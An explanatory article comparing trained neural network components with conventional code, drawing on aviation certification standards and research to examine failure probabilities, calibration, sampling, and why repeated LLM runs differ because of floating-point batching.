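# What distinguishes neural network components from conventional code

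## How a program is written and how a network is trained

The behaviour of a neural network component, such as the part of a car that finds pedestrians in camera images, depends mainly on a large set of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights automatically until the component's outputs match a collection of examples. In conventional code, people or tools specify the behaviour as instructions in a programming language. Both kinds of component take defined inputs and return defined outputs, and many products contain both.

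The difference between writing a program and training a network matters most to engineers who must show that a component is safe, because their methods were developed for conventional code. Some of the clearest accounts of both processes come from aviation, where aircraft makers need a regulator's approval for their software and must document how they made it.

### From requirement to code

An autopilot's altitude hold keeps an aircraft at the height the pilot has selected. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) uses it to illustrate the steps of DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software. Engineers start from what the whole aircraft must do. They assign part of that to software as high-level requirements, then refine these into low-level requirements that a programmer can work from. They also design an architecture,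 which sets out the software's parts and how control and data pass between them. Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor.

Suppose one low-level requirement is a warning whenever the aircraft has drifted more than 300 feet from the selected altitude. The program can compute the size of the gap, in either direction, with the single line abs(x1 − x2), where x1 is the selected altitude, x2 is the measured altitude, and abs removes any minus sign. A tester picks some inputs and works out the correct outputs from the requirement. With altitudes in thousands of feet, the input (3, 5) must give 2. If the program returns −2, the tester knows it is wrong without reading the code, and a programmer who reads the code will find that abs is missing.

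The requirement serves here as a specification, which is separate from the component and states the correct output for each input. A tester can check the program against the specification. The program can still be wrong, because programmers misread specifications and specifications leave cases out.

A machine can also generate conventional code, so being produced by a machine does not by itself distinguish a network from conventional code. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes an automotive supplier whose engineers drew engine-control logic as block diagrams in Simulink, a modelling tool, and caught errors by simulating the diagrams. A certified generator then produced the program in C. Nobody edited the C code; to change the control logic, the engineers changed the diagram and generated the code again. The result still counts as conventional code because its instructions follow from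 logic that an engineer laid out.

### From examples to weights

Nobody has a formula like abs(x1 − x2) that computes which airport sign a photograph shows from the brightness of its pixels. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to build a component that takes images from a forward-facing camera on an aircraft and returns the type and position of any sign.

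The team began with requirements too, but many of them concerned data. The images had to show signs at three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego); in fair weather, rain, snow and fog; at dawn, in the morning, in the afternoon and at dusk; and from 10 to 16 metres away. Other requirements set ranges for the camera's height and its sideways offset from the sign. Together, the listed conditions make 1,296 kinds of scene. The team generated its images with flight simulators. It treated the finished data sets as high-level software requirements, reasoning that the data directly define what the system does.

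Every training image needs a label, which gives the right answer for that image. Labeling can take a lot of human work. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how outside annotators labeled images for a network that finds runways during an approach. They followed precise instructions to mark the full visible edges of each runway, and a random sample from every batch was checked for quality.

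The engineers also choose an architecture, which for a network means the arrangement of its calculations. A typical network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function such as max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero. Dmitriev and colleagues ran two existing designs in parallel, one built around a 50-layer network and the other around a 19-layer one. A separate monitor blocks the output when the two designs give different sign types or positions that are too far apart. The architecture fixes which multiplications and additions happen but not the values of the weights, and with arbitrary weights the output is useless.

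EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, defines training as the process of optimising a model's weights for a given data set and task. The loss is a single number that grows with the mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels, and training usually lowers it by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next few examples. The learning rate controls the size of the steps. The runway detector's developers used four images per step and a base learning rate of 0.02, and they started with weights from earlier training.

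A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence by itself that a network will work on other inputs, because training adjusted the weights to fit those examples. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), therefore describes splitting the data into three sets. Engineers use training data to set the weights, validation data to tune the model and settle choices such as the number of layers or training rounds, and test data only to evaluate the result. After that the network is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change. Running it on new inputs is called inference.

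The 50-layer sign detector reached an average precision of 100% on its test images. The test and training images both came from a flight simulator, so the score is good evidence of how the detector performs on simulated scenes of the listed kinds, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform at a real airport with a wet camera lens.

### The same function by two routes

The altitude gap is simple enough to work through by hand as a network:

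h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The weights are the numbers 1 and −1 that multiply x1 and x2 in the upper lines, and the two 1s that multiply h1 and h2 in the last line. For the input (3, 5), h1 is max(0, −2), which is 0, and h2 is max(0, 2), which is 2. The output y is 2, which equals abs(3 − 5).

The program and the network match for every pair of numbers. When x1 is larger, h1 equals the gap and h2 is zero. When x2 is larger, h2 equals the gap and h1 is zero. When x1 and x2 are equal, h1, h2 and the output are all zero. The program and the network are therefore the same mathematical function, meaning a rule that pairs each input with an output. A tester who could only supply inputs and read outputs could not tell which was running.

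Training finds these weights from examples, though anyone who already knows the answer can write them down directly. Suppose an engineer fixes the upper two lines and leaves the last one as y = a·h1 + b·h2, with a and b both starting at 0.5. For the training example (3, 5), with the label 2, h1 is 0 and h2 is 2, so the network's output is 1. The loss is the squared error, (1 − 2)² = 1. The slope of the loss with respect to b is 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4, so raising b lowers the loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves b from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 0.04. Two more steps take b to 0.98 and then 0.996.

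The value of a has not changed, because its slope is 2 × (1 − 2) × 0 = 0. The last factor is h1, which is zero for this example and for every other example in which x2 is the larger number. If the training data contain only such examples, training ends with a loss close to zero and a network that returns 1 for the input (5, 3), although the gap is 2. If a had started at −3, the network would have fitted the same data equally well and returned −6 for (5, 3).

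Generalization is a trained network's behaviour on inputs that were not in its training data. The small network generalizes well to (10, 14), where it returns very nearly 4. Its output for (5, 3) is also generalization, but the starting value of a determined that output and the data had no influence on it. For that input, the requirement about altitude at least shows that 1 and −6 are both wrong. Unspecified generalization is behaviour on an input for which neither the data nor any written specification settles what the network should do.

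A programmer could make a similar mistake by writing x2 − x1 without the abs and testing only cases in which x2 is larger. The tests would pass, but the input (5, 3) would give −2. But a reviewer can spot the mistake in a single line of code just by reading it.

### Programming a sine and learning one

In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) compare writing a program with training a network, using the sine function as a teaching example. They exaggerate some contrasts on purpose.

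Coder A starts from a formula. Near zero, the sine of x is close to x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!, and a short loop adds up these five terms. A test at x = 6 returns 7.029, which must be wrong because a sine always lies between −1 and 1. (The correct value is about −0.28.) Coder A checks the calculation and finds that the last term contributed almost 28. The error can also be proved to be at most |x|¹¹/11!, which is tiny near zero but about 9 at x = 6. To fix this, Coder A uses the fact that the sine repeats every 2π and adds a line that shifts any large input into the range from −π to π, where the error stays below 0.008.

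Developer B has no formula and starts from a list of inputs between −4π and 4π, each labelled with its sine. B trains a small network on this list to minimise the average squared error. This network too sometimes returns values beyond 1, but B cannot tell from the weights which of them are responsible or how to correct them. To estimate the error, B trains ten networks separately and measures how much their answers differ. On new test points, the answers tend to differ more where the error is larger. B has no theory for deciding how much disagreement is too much, and has no grounds for trusting the network at all on inputs beyond 4π.

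The comparison is uneven because Tambon and colleagues let coder A know that the sine repeats and assumed that developer B did not. A developer who knew it could add the same input-shifting line of code before the network and would have no more trouble with large inputs than coder A had. Coder A's first version also failed well inside the range that the network's training data covered. Coder A still began with a mathematical statement about every x, and could derive from it both an error limit and a repair, whereas developer B began with a finite list of cases.

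Tambon and colleagues preferred conventional programming for computing a sine. They considered machine learning well suited to tasks such as image classification, where each input consists of very many numbers and people know little in advance about the function they want.

### Inputs and conditions of use

The input space of a component is the set of all inputs it could receive. For the sine it is the number line, and for the altitude gap it is all pairs of altitudes. For grey images of only 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, it contains about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. Most of these are visual noise that no camera would produce, but nobody can list the rest.

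Engineers narrow the task by stating the conditions under which a component is meant to work, called its operational design domain. An example is the sign classifier's list of airports, weather, times of day and distances. The list doesn't include night, so a sign at midnight is outside the domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that industries use the term differently. Car makers use it for the conditions for the whole system. EASA calls those the operational domain and keeps "operational design domain" for the learned part, where engineers have to describe the conditions in finer detail so that they can check the training data against them.

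Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a component receives in use and those its developers used for training and testing. Agogino and colleagues give changes in the time of day and the weather as examples. A shift can take a component outside its domain, as night would for the sign classifier. It can also happen within the domain, when the proportions of the conditions change but the domain still includes all of them. This would happen if a quarter of the training images showed fog and the aircraft then spent a winter at an airport that is usually foggy.

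### Frozen networks and the claim about chance

Some networks keep adjusting their weights while in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls these "learning AI" and calls networks that stay fixed in operation "learned AI". Engineers can assess learned AI before it enters service, and if they retrain it on new data, they assess the new version. Learning AI changes during operation, so nobody can approve each version in advance, and any safety argument has to cover the learning process itself. Everything that follows concerns frozen networks (learned AI).

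People often claim that machine learning differs from ordinary software because it is nondeterministic or probabilistic. Deterministic means, roughly, that the same complete input always gives the same output. Regulators sometimes use similar language. EASA's list of machine learning challenges includes the "stochastic origin" of its applications, where stochastic means that chance is involved. The FAA's roadmap calls for testing tools compatible with "the stochastic nature of AI", but it also describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms".

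There are four other candidates for the real difference. Networks may stand apart because no specification settles their behaviour on many of the inputs they will meet, or because their input spaces are so large and open that testing covers almost none of them. The difference may also lie in how they fail when the conditions of use move away from the conditions their data came from. The fourth candidate is design intent, the reason a part of a component is there and the requirement it serves. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) contrasts source code, which a person can read and link to a requirement, with weights that an algorithm has tuned and that engineers cannot in practice match to particular functions.

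## Definitions: is a trained network random?

Standards bodies as well as commentators claim that neural networks involve chance. EUROCAE develops standards for aviation equipment. According to its *WG-114* page, one aim of its AI working group is to find sensible ways to certify AI systems, which "unlike other avionics software" have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

The group works jointly with a committee of SAE International, another standards body. In August 2025 the joint committee showed the FAA a set of slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), with a different account. According to one slide, a machine learning model in service "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That slide mentions randomness only in connection with the supporting hardware, such as sensors and memory devices.

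The two statements conflict if "non-deterministic" has its ordinary meaning in computing. Writers on safety use this and similar words for several different things. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) attributes the "apparent non-determinism" of networks to two features. Engineers cannot tell from a network's internals how it will respond to new data, and they cannot trace requirements through to the code. Neither feature involves the same input producing different outputs.

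*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) states that a network's predictions "may be probabilistically calculated" and that its outputs can be wrong even after a fully reliable development process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) also describes the outputs as probabilistic, but adds that they are "neither random nor unpredictable".

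*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the boldest version of this claim, arguing that a trained network breaks the assumption that the same input gives the same output. It gives three reasons: nobody can trace the weights back to the requirements, the link between requirements and implementation is statistical, and a language model may choose its words by sampling. Only sampling affects whether the same input gives the same output.

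### Four words

A deterministic component gives the same output whenever its complete input, including any internal state, is the same. For example, a conventional program that smooths altitude readings by averaging the last ten can return different outputs for the same latest reading. It is still deterministic, because the nine earlier readings are part of its internal state.

*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) defines a process as nondeterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and as stochastic if, in addition, people can reason about its outcomes with probability theory. Rolling dice is stochastic. When two parts of a program race to update the same number, the result is nondeterministic but may not be stochastic, because it can depend on whatever else the computer is doing, and nobody has a reliable probability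 for that.

"Probabilistic" is the loosest of the four words. It means "described by probabilities", which can apply even to something completely fixed. A coin that has landed under a cup will not change, yet someone who has not looked gives heads a probability of one half. That probability reflects what the person knows. Other probabilities describe the inputs a component will receive, the training data its developers happened to collect, or random draws inside the component. An engineer learns very little from hearing a network called probabilistic unless the speaker specifies which kind of probability they mean.

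Cooper and colleagues use credit scoring to show which parts of machine learning are nondeterministic. If an engineer runs the same training code many times on different subsets of the data, the resulting models give the same applicant a range of credit scores. Training is therefore stochastic, and details of the software and hardware can add variation that probability theory doesn't cover. But once the lender has picked one model, each applicant has one score. Cooper and colleagues add that neither property is unique to machine learning, since many ordinary programs use randomness.

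The claim of randomness is true of training, the process that produces a frozen network. Conventional development isn't repeatable either, since two programmers given the same requirement will rarely write the same program.

Determinism guarantees the same output only for identical inputs. A deterministic function can give very different outputs for two images that differ by a single pixel. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a model will respond consistently to similar inputs, but determinism does not guarantee this. A camera on a taxiing aircraft almost never delivers the same pixels twice, so a sign detector may find a sign in one frame, miss it in the next, and look random to anyone watching. If an engineer replayed the recording, the detector would find and miss the sign in the same frames as before, provided that the computer did the arithmetic in the same way.

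### A failure rate without a random component

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), written at NASA's Ames Research Center, explains how engineers can give a frozen network a failure probability even if the network is deterministic.

A frozen model is a function f, so it always gives the same output f(x) for an input x. If each input also has a correct output, even one that nobody has written down, then the model is either right every time or wrong every time on any given input. Pai calls this behaviour systematic.

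Chance comes in with the inputs, because some of them turn up more often than others. Let Pr(x) be the long-run share of inputs that are x, and let wrong(x) be 1 if the model is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. The failure probability is then

P(failure) = sum over all x of wrong(x) × Pr(x)

In other words, it is the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong.

Suppose a model can receive only four inputs, A to D, and is wrong only on D, which might be a sign half covered by snow. The table gives the share of each input at two airports.

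| Input | Model's output | Share at first airport | Share at second airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.5 | 0.4001 |
| B | right | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | right | 0.1999 | 0.1999 |
| D | wrong | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Failure probability | | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

The model fails on one in 10,000 inputs at the first airport and one in ten at the second, although the function f and all its weights are identical in both columns. A failure probability describes a component together with a stream of inputs, so it is incomplete unless the engineer quoting it also says where the inputs came from. Pai raises the same concern about real components, whose miss rate may change over the years if the mix of inputs drifts.

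The formula requires a correct output for every input, and some tasks may not have one. Zhao and colleagues note that two people may label the same image differently. Cooper and colleagues observe that a credit score has no true value to compare it with. In such cases the problem is in the specification, and making the component perfectly repeatable would not fix it.

### When treating misses as random goes wrong

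Pai's main example shows that the distinction has practical consequences. A network looks for No Entry signs in images from a taxiing aircraft so the system can warn the crew. The network gets 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images, and the target is for this to happen in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

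To derive a requirement for the network, Pai treats each image as a separate random trial with the same chance of a miss. If that chance is 0.1, the probability of seven or more misses out of 12 is about 0.00005, which is well within the target.

Now suppose the aircraft moves so slowly that the 12 images are nearly identical. If they were exactly identical, a deterministic network would either find the sign in all 12 or miss it in all 12. With the same miss rate of 0.1, the system would fail one time in ten, about 2,000 times the rate calculated for separate trials. Taking 12 images helps only to the extent that they differ in ways that affect the network's output.

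Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent. He keeps the independence assumption for setting requirements, but engineers must verify that the finished component meets them on realistic sequences, in which one image resembles the next.

### The same formula for conventional code

The altitude program without its abs gives a similar result. The bug is deterministic, since the program is wrong whenever the aircraft is below its selected altitude. If the aircraft spends 1% of its time too low, the program's failure probability is 0.01. If a new autopilot tends to fly slightly low, that probability might rise to 0.6 without any change to the code.

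Software engineers have long measured reliability in this way. Zhao and colleagues give the same formula as Pai and equate it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems. This measure suits equipment that acts only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant. Software engineers call the shares Pr(x) the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes testing with inputs drawn from this profile as established practice for conventional systems, supported by industry standards.

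Aviation is an exception. According to Pai, its software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities, and safety analysts assign them only to hardware. The guidelines rely instead on a rigorous process for finding and correcting errors, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. Pai's analysis of the sign-detection system therefore leaves out logic errors in the conventional code, but it includes a failure probability for the network, which he calls a departure from conventional practice.

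Conventional code and trained networks are both deterministic, and both can be wrong on some inputs, so the mathematics does not require treating them differently. Engineers treat them differently because they expect different things from them. Zhao and colleagues describe a view of conventional software in which evidence from a process such as DO-178C builds confidence that the failure probability is exactly zero. Few people expect an image classifier to be right on every image, so its requirements allow some errors from the start. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance" on the same slide where they call a deployed model software. A "correct" model in the slide's sense is presumably one that meets its requirements. Pai's detector could miss one image in ten and still be correct in that sense, although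 its output for each of those images is wrong.

### Scores that add up to one

People call networks probabilistic partly because many of them return numbers that look like probabilities. The last step of a classifier usually turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This step, called softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support system that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The raw scores for these options are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax exponentiates the scores to get 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, then divides each by their sum, 19.125, to get shares of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The same scores always give the same shares, so a classifier that returns the option with the largest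 share involves no chance.

The top share of 0.637 can be read as the probability that the answer is right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its shares match how often it is right. A calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the inputs for which its top share is 0.8. Softmax does not guarantee calibration. Engineers can divide all the raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top share from 0.637 to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. The order of the options stays the same, so a classifier would give the same answers and be right equally often at all three temperatures. Because its top shares would differ, at most one of the three settings can be calibrated.

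Calibration also depends on the stream of inputs. Suppose the model in the table returns a top share of 0.9999 for all four inputs. At the first airport it is perfectly calibrated, because it is right on 99.99% of inputs. At the second it is right on only 90%, so 0.9999 is far too high. Engineers therefore have to check calibration against data from the place where the component will be used.

### Sampled words

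Language models provide the strongest support for the claim that networks are random. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If the decoder instead uses sampling, it picks at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

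To sample, the decoder lays the shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1. If the customer-support options were single tokens, looking up the order would occupy the line from 0 to 0.637, escalating from 0.637 to 0.839, asking for clarification from 0.839 to 0.981, and denying the request from 0.981 to 1. The decoder then obtains a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.7, the decoder picks escalation.

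The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, which is conventional code. The generator starts from an internal state, often set by a number called the seed, and computes a sequence that looks random but is the same whenever the starting state is the same. Hydari and Iqbal show that the output is then fully determined by the weights, the text so far, the decoding settings, the numerical environment and the generator's state. They compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, a conventional program that uses random draws but gives identical results when rerun with the same seed.

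A sampling language model is thus deterministic given its complete input, which includes the random number generator's state, but stochastic for a user who sees only the prompt. The user's view is reasonable, since providers rarely reveal the generator's state. But the randomness comes from the decoder, which engineers can switch to greedy decoding without changing the model's weights. The argument in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* therefore holds for language models with sampling turned on, if "input" means the prompt. It does not apply to a runway sign detector, which does no sampling.

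Sampling matters more when a language model can take actions. One different token may lead the customer-support system to escalate a case instead of looking up the order, which changes the rest of the run. A fixed seed cannot prevent all such differences, because a web page or database may have changed since the last run. A conventional program that reads a live database has the same problem.

### Randomness left on in use

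Some networks involve random draws of their own. Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets some units' outputs to zero so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally turn it off after training. Hydari and Iqbal note that PyTorch, a widely used programming library, then passes the values through unchanged.

Developers sometimes leave dropout on, however, and run the network several times on the same input to see how much the answers vary. Without dropout, the altitude network has h1 = 0 and h2 = 2 for the input (3, 5), and returns 2. If dropout sets each of h1 and h2 to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise, to keep the average the same, the network returns 0 on about half its runs and 4 on the others. A related design draws the weights from a probability distribution on each run.

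The word "stochastic" is accurate for these networks, at least for anyone who does not control the random number generator. Their developers added the randomness on purpose, usually to measure uncertainty. Such randomness is no more typical of networks in general than a simulation's random draws are of conventional code.

### Guarantees from learning theory

Probability also enters when engineers try to infer how a network will perform on new inputs. Pai shows that, for a classifier with two possible answers, the failure probability is the same quantity that learning theory calls generalization error, if every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0. Nobody can calculate it exactly without knowing all the inputs and their shares, but a test can estimate it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the estimate is likely to be off:

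P(|true error − test error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of independent test inputs and ε is the largest difference the engineers will tolerate. Pai's example allows a difference of 0.012 and a 0.001 probability that the estimate is off by more than that, which requires 26,393 independent samples.

The 0.001 is a probability over the choice of test images and does not describe how the network behaves on any one of them. If a thousand teams each collected 26,393 images of their own and tested the same frozen network on them, on average at most one team would get an error rate more than 0.012 away from the true rate. The inequality applies equally to a conventional program, because it uses only the count of right and wrong answers.

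Learning theory also offers guarantees based on the training data, and here the probability is over the draw of that data. Such guarantees are harder to get, because training chose the weights to fit those very examples. The simplest method is to demand that the inequality hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are N of them, the required number of examples becomes

n ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

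where δ is the accepted probability of a misleading sample. A network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With Pai's values for ε and δ, the formula then asks for about 77 billion independent training examples. This simple guarantee is therefore far too loose to be useful for a network of that size. EASA nevertheless asks applicants for quantifiable limits on generalization error, which, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, typically means combining theoretical analysis with extensive testing. Testing has a limit of its own: as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, point out, no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a large input space.

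A loose guarantee reflects the limits of what people can prove from the training data alone, and isn't evidence that the network is bad. A network trained on 50,000 images may work very well even though the formula gives no useful guarantee about it.

### The case for probabilistic claims

Someone who accepts all of this can still argue that safety claims about networks should be probabilistic. Engineers cannot check a network's answer to every image that an aircraft's camera might produce. There may well be a fixed line between the inputs that the network gets right and those it gets wrong, but nobody knows where it is. Engineers can, however, sample inputs from the conditions of use, count the errors and state a limit on the failure rate. Dong and colleagues hold that the apparent non-determinism of machine learning "explicitly requires" probabilistic claims. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge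 that such claims are controversial for conventional software, but consider them useful for machine learning because its uncertainties are naturally expressed as probabilities.

This is a good argument. A component with a failure probability of 0.0001 has only about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 independent tests without a failure, so passing them all is fairly strong evidence that a component's failure probability is lower than that. Zhao and colleagues also use evidence from development, such as formal checks of the network. This gives them partial confidence that the failure probability is below some limit, and their confidence grows as the component works without failing. When the initial evidence is consistent with several starting beliefs, they calculate with the least favourable one.

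Zhao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of probability. The failure probability reflects variation in the world, since it depends on which inputs arrive. An assessor's 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0001 reflects the limits of the assessor's knowledge. Neither is the probability that the network will change its answer to a given input.

Under this argument, tests of a network on a large input space still give statistical evidence, which holds only for a stated mix of inputs. Zhao and colleagues assume a frozen system in an unchanging environment in their calculation, and they call changes in the operational profile a major challenge for every safety argument that relies on experience in use. In the example with four inputs, 30,000 successful tests at the first airport would not be evidence that the network works at the second.

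A frozen network that uses no sampling is not random, because it gives the same answer every time it runs on the same image. If it were random, an engineer could run it three times on that image and take the majority answer, which would remove many of the errors. Adding a second identical copy of the network would protect only against broken hardware. Morikawa and Matsubara refer to probabilistic calculation, but they propose the right remedy for a component that makes the same mistake every time: redundant components that differ from one another, with different inputs, or with different models, training data and development teams.

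The argument also does not set networks apart from all other software. Engineers who can list all of a network's inputs can check each one without using probability, as Christensen and colleagues did for an aircraft collision-avoidance system on a fixed grid of inputs. A large conventional program may have far too many inputs to list, so its testers have to sample too. But they can also reason from the code. Coder A derived a limit on the sine program's error from the formula, without running any tests, and that limit covered every number between −π and π.

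## Repeated runs: when the same input gives different outputs

With sampling turned off (greedy decoding), a frozen language model should answer a given prompt the same way every time, but hosted models often return different texts. This variation is the best experimental evidence for the claim that networks are nondeterministic. Engineers have traced it to the way computers add numbers.

### Addition in a different order

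Computers store most fractions in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, explains the format with decimal numbers of three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but only three digits fit, so the computer stores 1250. An ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16 digits, which is still too few for the sum of 0.1 and 1e20 (a 1 followed by 20 zeros). As a result, the order of the steps matters:

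(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the sum in brackets. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so it remains in the result.

Language models usually run in 16-bit formats to save memory and time. The most common one, BF16, keeps only two or three significant digits, and the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043 and then 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

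### How other requests change the order

Providers run language models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. To keep a GPU busy, the server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. Small programs called kernels carry out each operation on the GPU, and many of them divide up the work differently depending on the batch size.

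*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with the example of a kernel adding a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it between two processors so that neither is idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor can take whole rows, so the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d.

Suppose the row is 1, 0.0027, 0.0016, 0.0027 and the GPU rounds every intermediate result to BF16. Processed alone, the row gives 1 + 0.0043, which rounds to 1.0078. In a batch of four, it gives 1, because each small number is rounded away when it is added. Real GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits and round to 16 bits only at the end, so a single sum is less likely to change. But a large model does billions of additions for every token, and each layer passes its rounding differences on to the next.

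### From a rounding difference to a different text

A tiny change in the scores changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs that produced the same text until they reached such a point. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "know" got 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

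Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common near-ties are. They recorded the gap between the two highest raw scores at 2.6 million token positions in three models. At about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, so the top token was at most 1.1 times as probable as the runner-up. Moving a BF16 model to a different type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063, enough to reverse many of these near-ties.

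Near-ties at 1% of positions can affect most answers, because an answer has hundreds or thousands of tokens. Let p be the share of positions at which rounding flips the choice, and L the number of tokens. If flips are spread independently over the positions, the share of answers with at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With one flip per 1,000 positions and answers of 1,000 tokens, the formula predicts that 63% of answers will contain at least one flip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues applied the same formula to their measured gaps and shifts. Across the 18 test conditions in which outputs differed, the predicted share was typically about 1.5 times the measured share. When gaps are small, the number of positions with a gap below a given size is roughly proportional to that size. Ten times more precision therefore reduces flips to about a tenth, and only exact agreement between runs removes them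 all.

After the first flip, the two runs no longer have the same input, because a language model reads its own earlier tokens before choosing the next one. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *LLM-42* by running 350 requests one at a time through a model with 8 billion weights, then again on a busy server that batched them together. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

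### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model returned 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, including the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They diverged at token 103, where they began to name his birthplace. 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the two answers are consistent.

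Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of the batch size. With the same weights and prompt, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The new kernels were slower because they could no longer divide the work in whichever way was fastest for each batch. To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from a model with 8 billion weights on a single GPU. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, took 26 seconds with its standard kernels. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better kernel for one of the operations brought this down to 42.

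The count of 80 texts comes from one prompt, one model and one server's traffic, and another prompt might give two texts or 500. The drop to a single text is more informative because only the kernels changed.

### A deterministic server with a hidden input

Thinking Machines Lab describes the server itself as deterministic: if exactly the same set of requests arrives again, every user gets exactly the same answer. An individual user, however, sends only one of those requests. The answer can be written as

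y = F(x, s)

where x is the user's prompt and s is everything else that affects the arithmetic, including the number of other requests in the batch. F always gives the same y for the same x and s. The user controls x and cannot see s, so y seems to vary at random. By the definition of a deterministic component, which refers to the complete input, the server qualifies.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether repeated runs give identical outputs, using a range of models and unmodified serving software. The outputs were bit-for-bit identical when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size all stayed the same. This was also true across two GPUs of the same type rented from different companies. Adding requests to the batch usually changed the results for the first request, but the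 content of the added requests never affected them. Of the factors Cankaya varied, only the batch size normally changes while a server is running, so a provider could make its answers reproducible by recording one extra whole number, the batch size, at each step.

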